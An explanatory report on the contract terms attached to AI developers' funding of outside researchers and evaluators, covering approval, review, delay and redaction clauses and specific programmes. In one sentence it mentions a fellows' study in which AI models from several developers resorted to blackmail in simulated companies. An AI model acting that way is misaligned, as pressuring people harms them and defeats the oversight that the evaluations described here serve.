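# Contract terms in AI developers' funding of outside research

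## Kinds of funding agreement and how a term can discourage a finding

AI developers, the companies that train and sell large AI models, support research by people outside their own staff, mostly at universities and nonprofit laboratories. They provide money, free use of a model, or access to systems that are closed to the public. Much of the resulting work examines the developers' own products, so a company may support a study that embarrasses it. The company's lawyers usually draft the terms of the support, which determine what researchers may study and what they may publish.

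### Forms of support

A gift is money given without a promised result or a right to one in return. Under a sponsored research agreement, the funder pays an institution for a defined project and receives stated rights. "Grant" is a looser word for money tied to a proposal or a plan of work. API credits are prepaid use of a developer's models through its programming interface, the channel by which software sends a model requests. Special model access lets outsiders work with things the public does not get, such as an unreleased model or one without its usual safeguards. In a paid evaluation, the developer hires an outside group to test a model, often before release. The usual arrangements look roughly like this:

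| Form | Who signs | What the funder receives | Room to negotiate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | The institution | Thanks, perhaps a progress report | Some, but there are few terms to argue over |
| Grant | The institution, or the researcher if the funder pays individuals | Reports on an agreed plan of work, sometimes more | Limited where every winner gets the same terms |
| Sponsored research agreement | An authorised officer of the institution | A defined project and stated rights, for example over inventions | The most: a contracts office can bargain clause by clause |
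| API credits | Often the researcher alone, by accepting online terms | Compliance with those terms, sometimes a report | Very little |
| Special model access | The institution or evaluation group, with a non-disclosure agreement | Secrecy about what the researcher saw, and often an early look at the findings | Varies a great deal with the evaluator's standing |
| Paid evaluation | The evaluation group, as a supplier | Test results, often with rights over them | Some, starting from the developer's own contract |

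The name of a funding agreement is a poor guide to what kind of agreement it is. The University of California's *Classification of Gifts and Sponsored Awards* (2022) requires staff to classify support by its conditions, whatever the funder calls it. Its examples are companies that call a payment a "gift" but require deliverables, and private foundations that use "grant" for nearly everything they give. Apart from federal money, support always counts as a sponsored award at the university if the funder gets intellectual property rights or directs how the university shares its results, or if the work involves testing proprietary material, including software, that the funder provided.

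The rule on testing applies to much AI research. The university counts "other resources" as support alongside money, so credits that a developer provides for testing its own model would seem to be a sponsored award, although the policy does not mention AI. Sponsored awards involve more paperwork, but they also bring in the sponsored projects office, whose job includes negotiating the terms. A researcher who simply clicks "accept" has nobody to negotiate for them.

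A true gift is the kind of funding least likely to discourage an unwelcome finding. Coastal Carolina University's *Gift Table*, a comparison for its staff, lists no restriction on information for gifts, whereas a sponsored award may require the university to protect the sponsor's secrets and may restrict or monitor publication. Gifts can still carry terms, however. At the University of California, a funder can require advance approval of press releases without turning its gift into a sponsored award, so a scientist could be free to publish a paper but need the funder's approval to announce it in a press release.

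Who signs an agreement determines who is bound by it. Ohio State's *Gift Agreement* page warns that only an official with delegated authority, not faculty or staff, can sign legally binding terms on the university's behalf. A professor who accepts a developer's online terms may therefore be bound personally, without the university's backing or a lawyer's review.

When a developer funds research with credits, the researcher controls the paper, but the developer still controls the supply of credits. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of evaluation projects in Africa, rates a team's independence as only "partial" if the team controls design and publication but relies on infrastructure that someone else can withdraw.

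Special access and paid evaluation overlap, since an evaluator may take the access and refuse the fee. The research group Transluce did this in its six-week pilot inside OpenAI. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce accepts no payment, while OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or credits, and promises in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that payment never depends on the results. That removes the most blatant conflict of interest, but *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) stresses another, which is that the developer controls the terms whether it invites an evaluator or hires one. "Controls" is perhaps a little strong, since some evaluators have won concessions,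 but a developer can always refuse to let anyone in.

### Several documents, one project

A researcher who asks to see "the contract" may need to ask for five documents. An award letter states the sum and the purpose. A main agreement covers publication, ownership and termination. A non-disclosure agreement defines confidential information, which the parties agree to keep secret. The terms of service govern the account the researcher uses to access the model, and the usage policy limits what anyone may do with the model. Different people may have accepted these documents at different times, and their terms may conflict.

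The contract excerpts in OpenAI's 2025 post differ on whether an evaluator who finds a flaw in a generally available model can publish the finding. One permits research publication only after OpenAI has reviewed and approved it in writing. Another makes everything the supplier produces confidential, including the finding. Under a third, the finding would be free to publish if the research was non-commercial, because the excerpt exempts such research from confidentiality when the results came from a generally available version of the technology. OpenAI presents these as illustrations from its agreements with outside testers, so they may never have applied to the same project, but a university could easily have agreements with a similar mix of terms.

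An order-of-precedence clause settles such conflicts by ranking the documents. A simple one might read, "If these documents conflict, the research agreement prevails over the non-disclosure agreement, and both prevail over the terms of service." To apply it, a reader first checks whether two provisions conflict, then follows the higher-ranked one. The first step is easy to get wrong. If the research agreement grants a right to publish but doesn't address what the researcher may test, it doesn't conflict with a ban on certain tests in the usage policy, so the ban still applies. Some clauses provide instead that the stricter term prevails, which can override a negotiated right to publish. If there is no clause, a court or arbitrator has to work out what the parties meant, perhaps preferring the later or more specific wording.

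The same device works inside a single document. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) reproduces the publication section of a research agreement between a university and a company. The company may require deletion of its confidential information from a manuscript. But it must let the investigator disclose enough about the data for a complete and accurate publication, and this duty overrides the power to delete because it applies "notwithstanding anything to the contrary".

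### How a term reaches a finding

The most direct restriction is an approval right, which lets the funder stop publication by withholding consent. When the nonprofit evaluator METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the write-up. METR (2026) said there was an informal understanding that OpenAI was checking for confidential material and intellectual property, and that METR changed no conclusions as a result of the review. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

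Delay is milder, but it can still make a finding much less useful. The company in the hiring agreement gets thirty days to review a manuscript and up to thirty more if it wants to file a patent. Two months is a short delay in most academic fields, but it may be too long for a warning about a model that people are using now or that its developer is about to replace.

A redaction right is the power to have specified information removed before publication. It allows the paper to be published but can remove the evidence for its findings. Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, has agreed terms of this kind with OpenAI. According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Readers may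 then have to trust that the missing evidence supports the conclusion.

Other terms can discourage a finding before it is made, so there is nothing to redact. *Silent Updates* (2026), a study of what developers disclose after releasing a model, found that six of nine providers have terms restricting benchmarking, the standard testing by which researchers compare models. Of the six, only Cohere forbids benchmarking outright. The other five have rules against building competing products, which the study interprets as plausibly covering benchmarking. Limits on access can have the same effect. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that overly restrictive terms could keep evaluators from pursuing unexpected findings, and recommends settling access rights before the review begins. In the pilot at OpenAI, Transluce can ask for more access as it goes, and OpenAI decides whether to grant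 it.

Researchers may also avoid, soften or withhold work because they fear the consequences, even when nobody has ordered them to. This is called a chilling effect. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes something close to it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and none of them had the right to approve the public report, but they could leave silently at any point before approving the release of their non-public information. METR wrote that it depends on good working relationships with companies, and that this affected its judgement calls. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. If that description is right, readers lost little. But METR was under this pressure even though the companies had no approval right. It is hard to measure how often this happens, partly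 because no redaction marks show where a claim was left out.

### Why developers want terms

Some of the reasons for restricting publication are good. A researcher with deep access may see trade secrets, such as how a company trains its models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two grounds for keeping some safety information private: it could help malicious actors, or it is commercially sensitive. Conversation logs may contain users' private details. A paper that explains exactly how to defeat a safeguard can serve as instructions for misuse. OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). In many countries, an inventor who publishes before filing for a patent loses the right to one. Evaluators accept much of this. METR called it "very reasonable"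 for developers to check outside reports for accidental disclosure of sensitive intellectual property.

Each of these reasons supports only a limited power. Filing a patent requires a short delay, and protecting a trade secret requires deleting a passage. Fixing a security flaw takes time, and some working details may have to be left out of the paper. None of these reasons seems to require a veto over a paper's conclusions.

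### Four questions for any clause

A reader can tell how far a clause goes beyond what its purpose requires by asking who decides, on what grounds, for how long, and whether the researcher may disclose the clause.

"Who decides" includes who settles disputes. Transluce can take a disagreement over redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is more recourse than most researchers have, though it remains within OpenAI's own structure. "For how long" covers both the wait before publication and the duration of the duty of confidentiality. An agreement can limit review to thirty days and still impose a permanent duty of confidentiality. In one of OpenAI's excerpts, the duty ends after two years, except for trade secrets, which stay protected for as long as they remain trade secrets.

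A researcher may be free to reveal that a clause exists but not whether the funder used it. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could reveal whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the arrangement.

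Two invented clauses show the questions at work. The first is narrow:

> The Institution shall send the Funder each manuscript 30 days before submission. Within that period the Funder may require the removal only of information that it supplied and marked confidential in writing. After 30 days the Institution may publish. Either party may disclose this clause.

The institution decides whether to publish, and the funder can remove only information marked "confidential". An outsider could check whether the information carries that mark. The wait ends after thirty days even if the funder never replies, and anyone may read the clause. However, a funder that marks every file "confidential" could remove a lot, and the clause sets no date after which the removed material can be published. An expiry date would help, as would a sentence like the one in the hiring agreement that protects complete and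 accurate publication.

The second is broad:

> The Researcher shall not publish or present any Results without the Funder's prior written consent. The Results and the terms of this Agreement are Confidential Information.

Under this term, the funder alone decides and needs no grounds, so it can refuse publication because it dislikes the finding. It has no deadline, so it can also block publication by not replying. The secrecy has no end date. The researcher cannot tell a journal, a co-author or a reader why the paper never appeared, because the explanation is confidential too. "Any Results" also covers work on models that are already public, where the funder may have no secret to protect.

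The broad version is shorter and looks more like boilerplate, so it is easy to sign. It is also close to real wording. OpenAI's 2025 excerpts include a requirement of written approval before any publication, a definition that makes the supplier's work confidential, and another that makes the agreement's own terms confidential. OpenAI says its review is for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the approval excerpt does not limit it to those grounds. Even if a developer never uses this power to suppress a result, a doctoral student choosing a thesis topic has to plan around what the clause allows, because the contract does not require the developer to show that restraint.

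## What current developer programmes publish about their terms

A developer's programme page seldom contains all the terms of an award. It usually links to other documents, which link to more, and some terms arrive only with the award letter. To find out which terms apply, a researcher has to read every document that the page incorporates (makes part of the agreement by referring to it). Phrases such as "subject to", "governed by" and "supplement" usually indicate incorporation.

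### Following the documents

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program is a good one to practise on, because the award is small and the trail is long. OpenAI gives successful applicants up to $1,000 in API credits, which they can spend on any of its publicly available models within twelve months. The trail runs as follows:

1. The programme page asks applicants to read OpenAI's sharing and publication policy. It also reminds safety researchers that they must still follow the usage policies and "other applicable OpenAI policies".
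2. In OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy*, the company welcomes research publications about its API and asks researchers to report safety or security problems immediately. If a publication concerns security or misuse, OpenAI "may want to take appropriate actions to protect our users".
3. OpenAI's *Business Terms* incorporate the sharing policy, the usage policies, a set of service terms and any other policy that OpenAI provides in writing. A services agreement that OpenAI published in 2025 covers similar ground and makes the customer the owner of whatever the model produces. A researcher needs to know which of the two the account accepted.
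4. Under OpenAI's *Service credit terms*, dated January 2026, nobody can transfer credits to another person. OpenAI can suspend the balance, and it can change the terms by posting a new version.
5. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, the credits stay with the account and institution in the original application, so a researcher who moves to another university has to apply again.

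The sharing policy gives OpenAI no right to read or approve a paper before it is published. The policy does not define "appropriate actions", which probably means fixing the flaw or warning customers. It still offers a sample acknowledgement that mentions GPT-3, a model from 2020, so its drafters may not have had today's research in mind.

OpenAI can change the credit terms by posting a new version, so a researcher should save a dated copy of every document on the day they accept an award. OpenAI also gives academics free ChatGPT subscriptions. *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, the help page for that programme, refers users to their own award details or their institution's order form. Awards from before a change in November keep their earlier terms, so two colleagues in the programme may have different terms.

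Some programmes have a clause that determines which terms prevail in a conflict. The terms of an OpenAI programme for maintainers of open-source software supplement the company's general terms and prevail over them only "with respect to the Program".

Applicants for Google's academic research awards accept the application terms on behalf of their university. Applicants to AI for Science, an Anthropic credit programme, promise that they have every consent they need from their employer. In either case, a professor who has not asked the contracts office could be making a false statement.

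### Which programmes are open

As of December 2026, most standing offers are for free model use, while cash usually comes through calls that open for a few weeks. OpenAI reviews applications for its API credits every three months. In July 2026 it launched the free ChatGPT subscriptions to run alongside the credits and its existing product for universities (R&D World, *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*).

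Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes up to $50,000 in credits per project through AI for Science and 10,000 subscription seats that are free or discounted for a year. Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program also provides free credits for safety and alignment research, but not access to unreleased models. Anthropic's *How can I access the Claude API?* still directs alignment researchers to that programme, and makes all API access subject to the company's Commercial Terms of Service.

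Access to an unreleased model can come with narrower terms. Under OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024), safety researchers who tried forthcoming models such as o3-mini could use them only for safety research. OpenAI could review their prompts to enforce the terms.

Anthropic's Fellows Program supports people instead of projects. Fellows spend four months on a safety question, usually starting from an idea an Anthropic mentor pitched, and Anthropic provides about $15,000 a month for computing. Fellows in the May and July 2026 cohorts also received a stipend of $3,850 a week. More than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025, and over 65% have published work from the fellowship. Applications are rolling, but the deadline for the January cohort was October 18.

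OpenAI's main university programme is NextGenAI, a consortium that began in March 2025 with 15 research institutions. It has $50 million for grants, computing and API access, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches NextGenAI consortium with 15 research institutions and $50M in funding* (2025). Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a 2026 pilot in which the company supported research with data, letting groups at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluator METR design studies of how people use its Claude models. Anthropic is still deciding whether it can expand the pilot.

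The cash calls have mostly closed:

- OpenAI's call for research on AI and mental health offered $2 million, which it planned to award by the middle of January 2026, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported.
- Google's 2026 academic research awards took applications from June 26 to August 7. Google's *Application Companion* (2026), the guide for applicants, limits that round to quantum computing, so it was no help to someone who wanted to test Google's AI models. The gifts in one topic went up to $100,000, or more for exceptional proposals, according to Google's *Quantum computing security*.
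- Google's 2025 call on online safety and privacy, Google's *Trust, Safety, Security, & Privacy Research Award*, also offered gifts and has closed.
- The Amazon Research Awards had rounds in fall 2025 and spring 2026. University of Central Florida's *Call for proposals* (2025) puts the typical award at $70,000 to $80,000 in cash, with credits for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, on top or instead.
- Amazon's Nova AI Challenge, a competition between university teams, closed to 2026 applicants on December 7, 2025. ACL's *Call for Proposals* (2025) scheduled the announcement of the winners for October 2026.

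The table compares the terms that developers and universities have published. "Not stated" means the programme's own public documents do not cover the point.

| Programme | Support | Recipient | Governing documents | Publication | Ownership of results | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Up to $1,000 in API credits | Affiliated researcher or research nonprofit | Sharing policy, usage policies, API contract, credit terms | Welcomed; possible "appropriate actions" over security or misuse | Customer owns model output | Not stated on the programme page |
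| NextGenAI | Share of $50 million in grants, computing and API access | University or other research institution | The institution's agreement with OpenAI | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement |
| Anthropic AI for Science | Up to $50,000 in credits per project | Researcher or team | Programme rules, privacy policy, account's terms of service | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
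| Anthropic Fellows Program | Weekly stipend, plus about $15,000 a month for computing | Individual | Not stated | Public output intended | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic usage-data pilot | Aggregated data and research support | Three research groups | Collaboration agreement with each group | Free, after review on four grounds | Not stated | Anthropic reviews for its confidential information |
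| Google academic research awards, 2026 | Gifts up to about $100,000 | University | Application terms, call page, applicant guide | No legal duty to share results of a gift | Not stated for gifts; other awards normally require open-sourcing | Application is not confidential; results not stated |
| Amazon Research Awards | Gift, typically $70,000–$80,000, and/or cloud credits | University | Gift letter, programme rules | Encouraged | Amazon keeps no rights | Check the programme rules |
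| Amazon Nova AI Challenge, 2024–25 | $250,000 restricted grant, plus cloud services | University | Competition rules, materials licence, other documents Amazon requires | Amazon's written approval before submission | Team or university owns its system; Amazon owns the output and gets a broad licence | No disclosure of non-public materials outside the team |

### Gifts and signed agreements

Amazon's two programmes have very different terms. The Amazon Research Awards are unrestricted gifts to a university. Amazon keeps no intellectual property rights in the work and encourages recipients to publish it and release their code, according to University at Albany's *Amazon Science*. In a 2024 FAQ for applicants, Amazon stated that the funding does not transfer or license any intellectual property. Amazon assigns each project a contact at the company and encourages researchers to stay in touch,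 but this does not give it a right to review the paper.

Amazon's Nova AI Challenge pays more and requires much more of recipients. In the 2024–25 edition, student teams either built protections into models that write code or built systems to attack those models. Each selected team's university could receive a $250,000 restricted research grant. Every team had to give Amazon a technical article detailed enough for others to replicate the work, which Amazon would publish at the end. Teams needed Amazon's written approval before submitting any other paper to a journal or conference. They had to send Amazon the paper two weeks before the deadline and make any changes it requested to protect "confidential or other sensitive information".

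The rules do not define "sensitive". They separately ban publishing any model output without approval, and that output is most of the evidence for a team that attacks models. In its answers to applicants for the 2026 edition, Amazon again required teams to send papers for review and approval two weeks before the submission deadline.

Amazon has reasons for some of these terms. It gave the teams non-public models and data, and the attacking teams were producing prompts that could make a model write malicious code. But the approval clause is not limited to those concerns.

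A reader who sees "funded by Amazon" at the end of a paper therefore can't tell whether Amazon had to approve it. The acknowledgement would need to name the programme and, ideally, the year.

Google offers both unrestricted gifts and other awards through one scheme. Applicants describe how they intend to share their results, and the *Application Companion* states that for an unrestricted gift this plan creates "no legal requirements once a project is selected for funding". If an award is not a gift, usually because the research has to use a particular Google product, the recipient must open-source the software, models and other intellectual property it develops, unless a separate agreement with Google says otherwise. The open-source rule makes results hard to withhold, but it may be a problem for a university that hopes to patent or license them.

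The application terms still apply to gifts. They include an indemnity, a promise to cover Google's losses from certain claims, including those arising from the "use of any Support". Google doesn't define "Support", but if it means the award, a university could be liable under the indemnity even when a gift carries no legal requirements on sharing results. Neither the terms nor the guide gives the full position, so a contracts office needs to read them together.

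In its faculty guidance, *Amazon Research Awards* (2026), the University of Washington warns that Amazon's award email will probably include a gift letter. It tells professors not to sign the letter, because the designated signatory in the fundraising office has to do so.

Many awards combine cash with computing, and the word "gift" may describe only the cash. *Unlock Funding and Compute for Your ML Research!*, a university lab's notice about another Google scheme, lists an unrestricted gift of $25,000 to $100,000 alongside free use of Google's specialised AI chips through its cloud service. A researcher with such an award should check the terms of the cloud account separately.

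### When the public pages are silent

If a programme page does not mention publication, the award may have no publication clause, or the clause may be in a document the applicant has not seen yet.

In 2026, Google's charitable arm, Google.org, ran a challenge to fund AI for science. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026), a notice for its researchers, lists awards of $500,000 to $3 million and participation in a Google.org accelerator under "Award Terms & Amount". Applicants also had to accept application terms when they submitted. On April 2, Warner (2026), who directs sponsored projects at UC Irvine, told colleagues that no part of the University of California could apply. The terms included an indemnity, warranties and a waiver of legal rights, and Google had described them as nonnegotiable.

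The University of California and other American universities took their objections to Google, which then revised the terms. Irvine opened the call to its researchers, with a new deadline of May 1. The university had refused terms about liability, so the dispute isn't evidence that Google wanted control over findings. It does show that a summary can omit the clauses that stop a university from applying, and that terms described as "nonnegotiable" may change within a few weeks when enough universities object. The terms for Google's academic research awards now limit a public university's indemnity to what university policy permits, possibly because of the same objections.

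Google also warned in the form for the science challenge that it would not treat ideas in an application as confidential or proprietary. An applicant who planned to expose a weakness in a Google product would have had to describe the plan to Google without any promise of secrecy. The application terms for the academic awards contain a similar warning.

Anthropic's AI for Science programme has a different gap. Its rules are public and fairly complete, but none of the fourteen sections covers who may publish or own the results. For Anthropic's use of prompts and outputs, the rules refer to the terms of service on the researcher's account, so a careful applicant would check those terms next. The rules also include a clause making them the "entire agreement" on their subject, which makes a hidden side agreement less likely but does not cancel the account's terms on other subjects.

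Public information about Anthropic's Fellows Program includes the share of fellows who have published, but not the terms governing publication. If over 65% have published, Anthropic clearly allows the release of a lot of work, including a study in which models from several developers resorted to blackmail in simulated companies. But the figure doesn't show whether Anthropic had to approve those papers, or why the remaining fellows have not published. Some may still be writing, and some projects fail. A prospective fellow should ask for the agreement before giving up another job.

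### Agreements the public can read

The 2024–25 Nova rules come closest to a complete agreement between a developer and university researchers. They are public and cover money, publication, ownership, secrecy, publicity and disputes. But they refer to several documents outside the text, including a licence for the models and data that Amazon supplied. Before its team could begin, each university also had to sign "any agreements or other documents" that Amazon required. The grant agreement could have added to the published terms or relaxed them.

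The most unusual terms in Anthropic's AI for Science rules concern the researcher. Participants give Anthropic permanent permission to use their names, photographs and voices in advertising, without payment or notice, unless the law forbids it. A scientist whose results embarrass Anthropic could therefore still appear in its promotional material. Participants must also take part in surveys and interviews, and Anthropic can publish anonymised findings from them. Anthropic can cancel the programme at its sole discretion.

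Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes its agreements with the three research groups in the usage-data pilot. According to the appendix, Anthropic's review rights covered only user privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and research accuracy. The researchers were otherwise free to publish even inconvenient findings. They had about 60 days to analyse the data and share a first write-up. Anthropic then requested some corrections to their descriptions of its method.

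This is much more than most programmes disclose, and it includes figures for how Anthropic used its powers. The researchers never saw conversations, only categories of conversation and the number in each. Before handing over the data, Anthropic removed or redacted 1.9% of the categories for Stanford, 3.33% for Oxford and 1.8% for METR. It told the groups why, and said it had removed only descriptions of how users got round its safeguards. The Oxford figure excludes one question, whose results Anthropic withheld because it suspected bad wording had made them misleading.

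That last decision may well have been right, but the Oxford group could not check it against the conversations. "Research accuracy" is the broadest of the four grounds, since a company can sincerely believe that an unwelcome conclusion is inaccurate. Anthropic says the conclusions belong to the researchers alone. The wording of the agreements would show whether a group could publish despite Anthropic's objection.

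A full NextGenAI agreement would be the most informative, because the partnerships go beyond paying for research. University of Michigan's *U-M, OpenAI launch partnership to expand AI research* announces joint projects with OpenAI as well as funding and computing power. In a joint project, the funder may be a co-author and so have a say over the paper even if no publication clause gives it one.

Michigan and two other members, the University of Georgia and the California State University system, are public universities. State public-records laws generally let outsiders request a public university's contracts, although the university can often withhold trade secrets. A request should cover the main agreement, its amendments, project descriptions, non-disclosure agreements and any policies the agreement incorporates. Otherwise the university could comply by releasing only a main agreement that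 leaves the publication terms to an attachment.

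## Pre-publication review, delay and redaction

Pre-publication review is the funder's right to see a manuscript before the researcher makes it public. The important part of the clause is what the funder may do after reading the manuscript, because review alone does not prevent publication. The table lists the usual versions of the clause from weakest to strongest, with short model wording for each.

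| Clause | Model wording | What the funder can do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | "The Institution shall send the Funder a copy of each manuscript on the day it submits it." | Prepare a response |
| Right to comment | "The Funder may comment within 14 days. The Institution shall consider the comments and decide what to change." | Point out errors and argue |
| Fixed delay | "If the Funder asks in writing during the review period, the Institution shall wait up to 30 more days so that the Funder can file a patent application." | Postpone the paper once |
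| Redaction of defined information | "The Institution shall remove information that the Funder supplied and marked confidential. The Funder may not require the removal of Results." | Take out its own secrets |
| Approval | "The Institution shall not publish without the Funder's written consent." | Stop the paper |

A few words can turn one of the weaker clauses into an approval right. If the institution must "address the comments to the Funder's satisfaction", the funder can block publication indefinitely by saying it is not satisfied. A delay "until the parties have resolved the Funder's concerns" has no end date. Even a clause with a deadline can fail if it doesn't cover what happens when the funder doesn't reply in time, so a careful drafter adds that the institution may then publish.

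The grounds for redaction matter just as much. Consider this clause:

> The Funder may require the Institution to remove any information that could cause the Funder reputational harm.

A clause that lets a developer remove material that could harm its reputation lets it remove unfavorable findings. Suppose a laboratory finds that a developer's chatbot gives dangerous advice about medication in 12% of test conversations. Publishing that figure could harm the developer's reputation, so the developer may remove it, along with the examples and the sentence in the abstract that reports it. The worse the finding, the stronger the developer's case for cutting it. Requiring the developer to act "reasonably" hardly helps, because a reasonable person would agree that the finding could harm the developer's reputation.

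"Sensitive information" and "legitimate business interests" have the same defect, as does "misleading" if the funder decides what is misleading. The safest fix is to list the permitted grounds and state that an unfavourable finding is never one of them. Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI, quoted earlier, include a version of that protection.

### How thirty days becomes five months

Suppose an agreement allows a 30-day review, a 60-day extension for patents and a new 30-day review of every revised manuscript. A group finishes its paper early for a May 14 conference deadline and sends it to the funder on March 1.

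| Date | Event | Days elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | The funder receives the manuscript | 0 |
| March 31 | On the last day of review, the funder reports a possible invention | 30 |
| May 14 | The conference deadline passes | 74 |
| May 30 | The patent extension ends, and the group submits a revised version for review | 90 |
| June 29 | The second review ends, and the group revises again | 120 |
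| July 29 | The third review ends | 150 |

The table assumes that nobody breaches the agreement or acts in bad faith, and that the authors make each revision in a day. With *r* revisions and a single patent extension, the waiting time is 30(1 + *r*) + 60 days. If the funder can claim a new extension at every review, it is 90(1 + *r*) days, or 270 days for two revisions. Neither formula has an upper limit, since nobody knows in advance how many revisions a paper will need. The funder can add to the number, because each change it requests produces another version to review.

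To be sure of meeting the May deadline, the group would have to send a finished paper by February 13 and make no changes after that. That is hard in machine learning, where people often run experiments until the final week.

A funder's 30-day review can still conflict with a conference's deadline after the paper is accepted. If the conference allows three weeks to prepare the final version, the authors would have to leave out the corrections that peer reviewers asked for, persuade the funder to review the paper faster, or break the agreement.

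A single clock prevents most of this:

> The Funder's review of a manuscript, including any delay for patents, ends 60 days after the Funder first receives it. After that the Funder may review only new material in a revised version, for no more than five working days.

Under this clause the group could submit on April 30, two weeks early. Sixty days should usually be enough to file for the patent too, because in the United States an inventor can file a provisional application. This needs no formal claims and holds the filing date for a year, and much of its text can come from the manuscript.

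It also matters whether the funder's review period is counted back from submission or from publication. If the funder only has to see the paper before publication, it can review the paper at the same time as the conference's reviewers. But those reviewers might see a secret the funder later removes, so developers tend to want the period counted back from submission.

### What universities accept

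Research universities in the United States commonly let funders briefly review a paper before publication but refuse them a right to approve it. They typically allow thirty to sixty days for review, and ninety is towards the upper end. The agreement in the hiring study mentioned earlier is therefore fairly ordinary.

Stanford's policy on openness in research generally bars secret projects. It counts a project as secret if the sponsor can restrict publication for longer than it reasonably needs to check for its own confidential information, or if confidential data are so central that a group member without access to them could not participate fully in the intellectual work. The second test could apply to a study of an unreleased model even if the publication clause is generous. The University of California's rules on sponsored projects do not let a sponsor make the final decision on what the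 university publishes.

Universities don't always reject approval clauses. University teams competed in Amazon's Nova AI Challenge, which had one. A contest may get less scrutiny than a research contract, or a contracts office may decide that the clause isn't worth disputing for a single competition.

Export controls give American universities another reason to refuse approval rights. US law restricts the transfer of certain technology abroad. It also treats sharing that technology with a foreign national inside the country as an export, so a laboratory may need a government licence before a doctoral student from overseas can work with it.

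The fundamental research exclusion keeps most university research outside US export controls. The Export Administration Regulations, the main US export rules for commercial technology, define fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The principle dates from a 1985 presidential directive, NSDD-189.

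The regulations allow ordinary review. A university keeps the exclusion if the sponsor reads a manuscript solely to find proprietary information that the sponsor supplied, or to protect patent rights with no more than a temporary delay. A right to approve publication or to remove anything "sensitive" goes beyond those purposes. A university that accepts either right can lose the exclusion for the affected results until the restriction ends.

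A project that loses the exclusion can still be legal, since plenty of AI research involves no technology that needs a licence. But the university has to check, and it may have to keep some students out of the project while it does. A professor's private promise can have the same effect as a signed clause. A professor who assures a company by email that nothing will be published without its agreement may have accepted a restriction.

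The exclusion covers what the research produces, not the developer's own materials. If a developer lends a laboratory the weights of an unreleased model (the numbers the model learned in training), export controls could apply to the weights even if the laboratory is free to publish all its results.

### What evaluators have agreed to

Evaluation groups outside universities negotiate without such policies, and some have accepted terms that a university would probably refuse. METR disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had required review and approval of the text because METR had seen sensitive information. METR added that no other report then on its website had been subject to this requirement. It later accepted the same condition for GPT-5.6 Sol.

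OpenAI describes the outside testing of GPT-5 as open-ended work in which teams apply their own methods. That may be accurate, but although METR was fully free to choose its tests, it did not have full control over its report.

A developer can also write up outside testers' findings itself. In its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it reports these findings "where possible and relevant" in its system cards, the documents it publishes about a model's testing. When a finding appears only in a system card, the developer chooses the wording and so doesn't need a right to redact it.

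In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) cites two people familiar with the companies' private negotiations who said the companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies were worried that people working inside their offices would take secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having laboratory staff watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working inside two laboratories at once.

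Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted strict control in their talks with evaluators until at least October 5, and that Anthropic's position towards some evaluators had shifted by October 8. OpenAI told Reuters that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes secret details, and that evaluators can disclose large cuts.

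Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. Six METR employees have access similar to that of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish. As Stan recounts, Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before decide their own methods, findings and publications. With new firms, it keeps the right to review and approve reports while they learn how its models work, which it presents as a temporary arrangement. A reader of an Anthropic evaluation therefore needs to know which kind of evaluator wrote it.

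OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, a post announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. All four can publish independently about work within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. If the evaluator can refuse, a right to request a delay is weaker than a right to impose one.

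Who receives money is a separate question from who controls the text:

| Evaluator and developer | Money and other support | The developer's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | No payment; free model use, equipment and workspace | Can require redactions, which METR may disclose |
| Faculty, Accenture's AI arm, at Anthropic | Paid | Greater than over METR |
| METR at OpenAI | No payment, because METR takes no money from AI companies | Can redact confidential information and request a delay |
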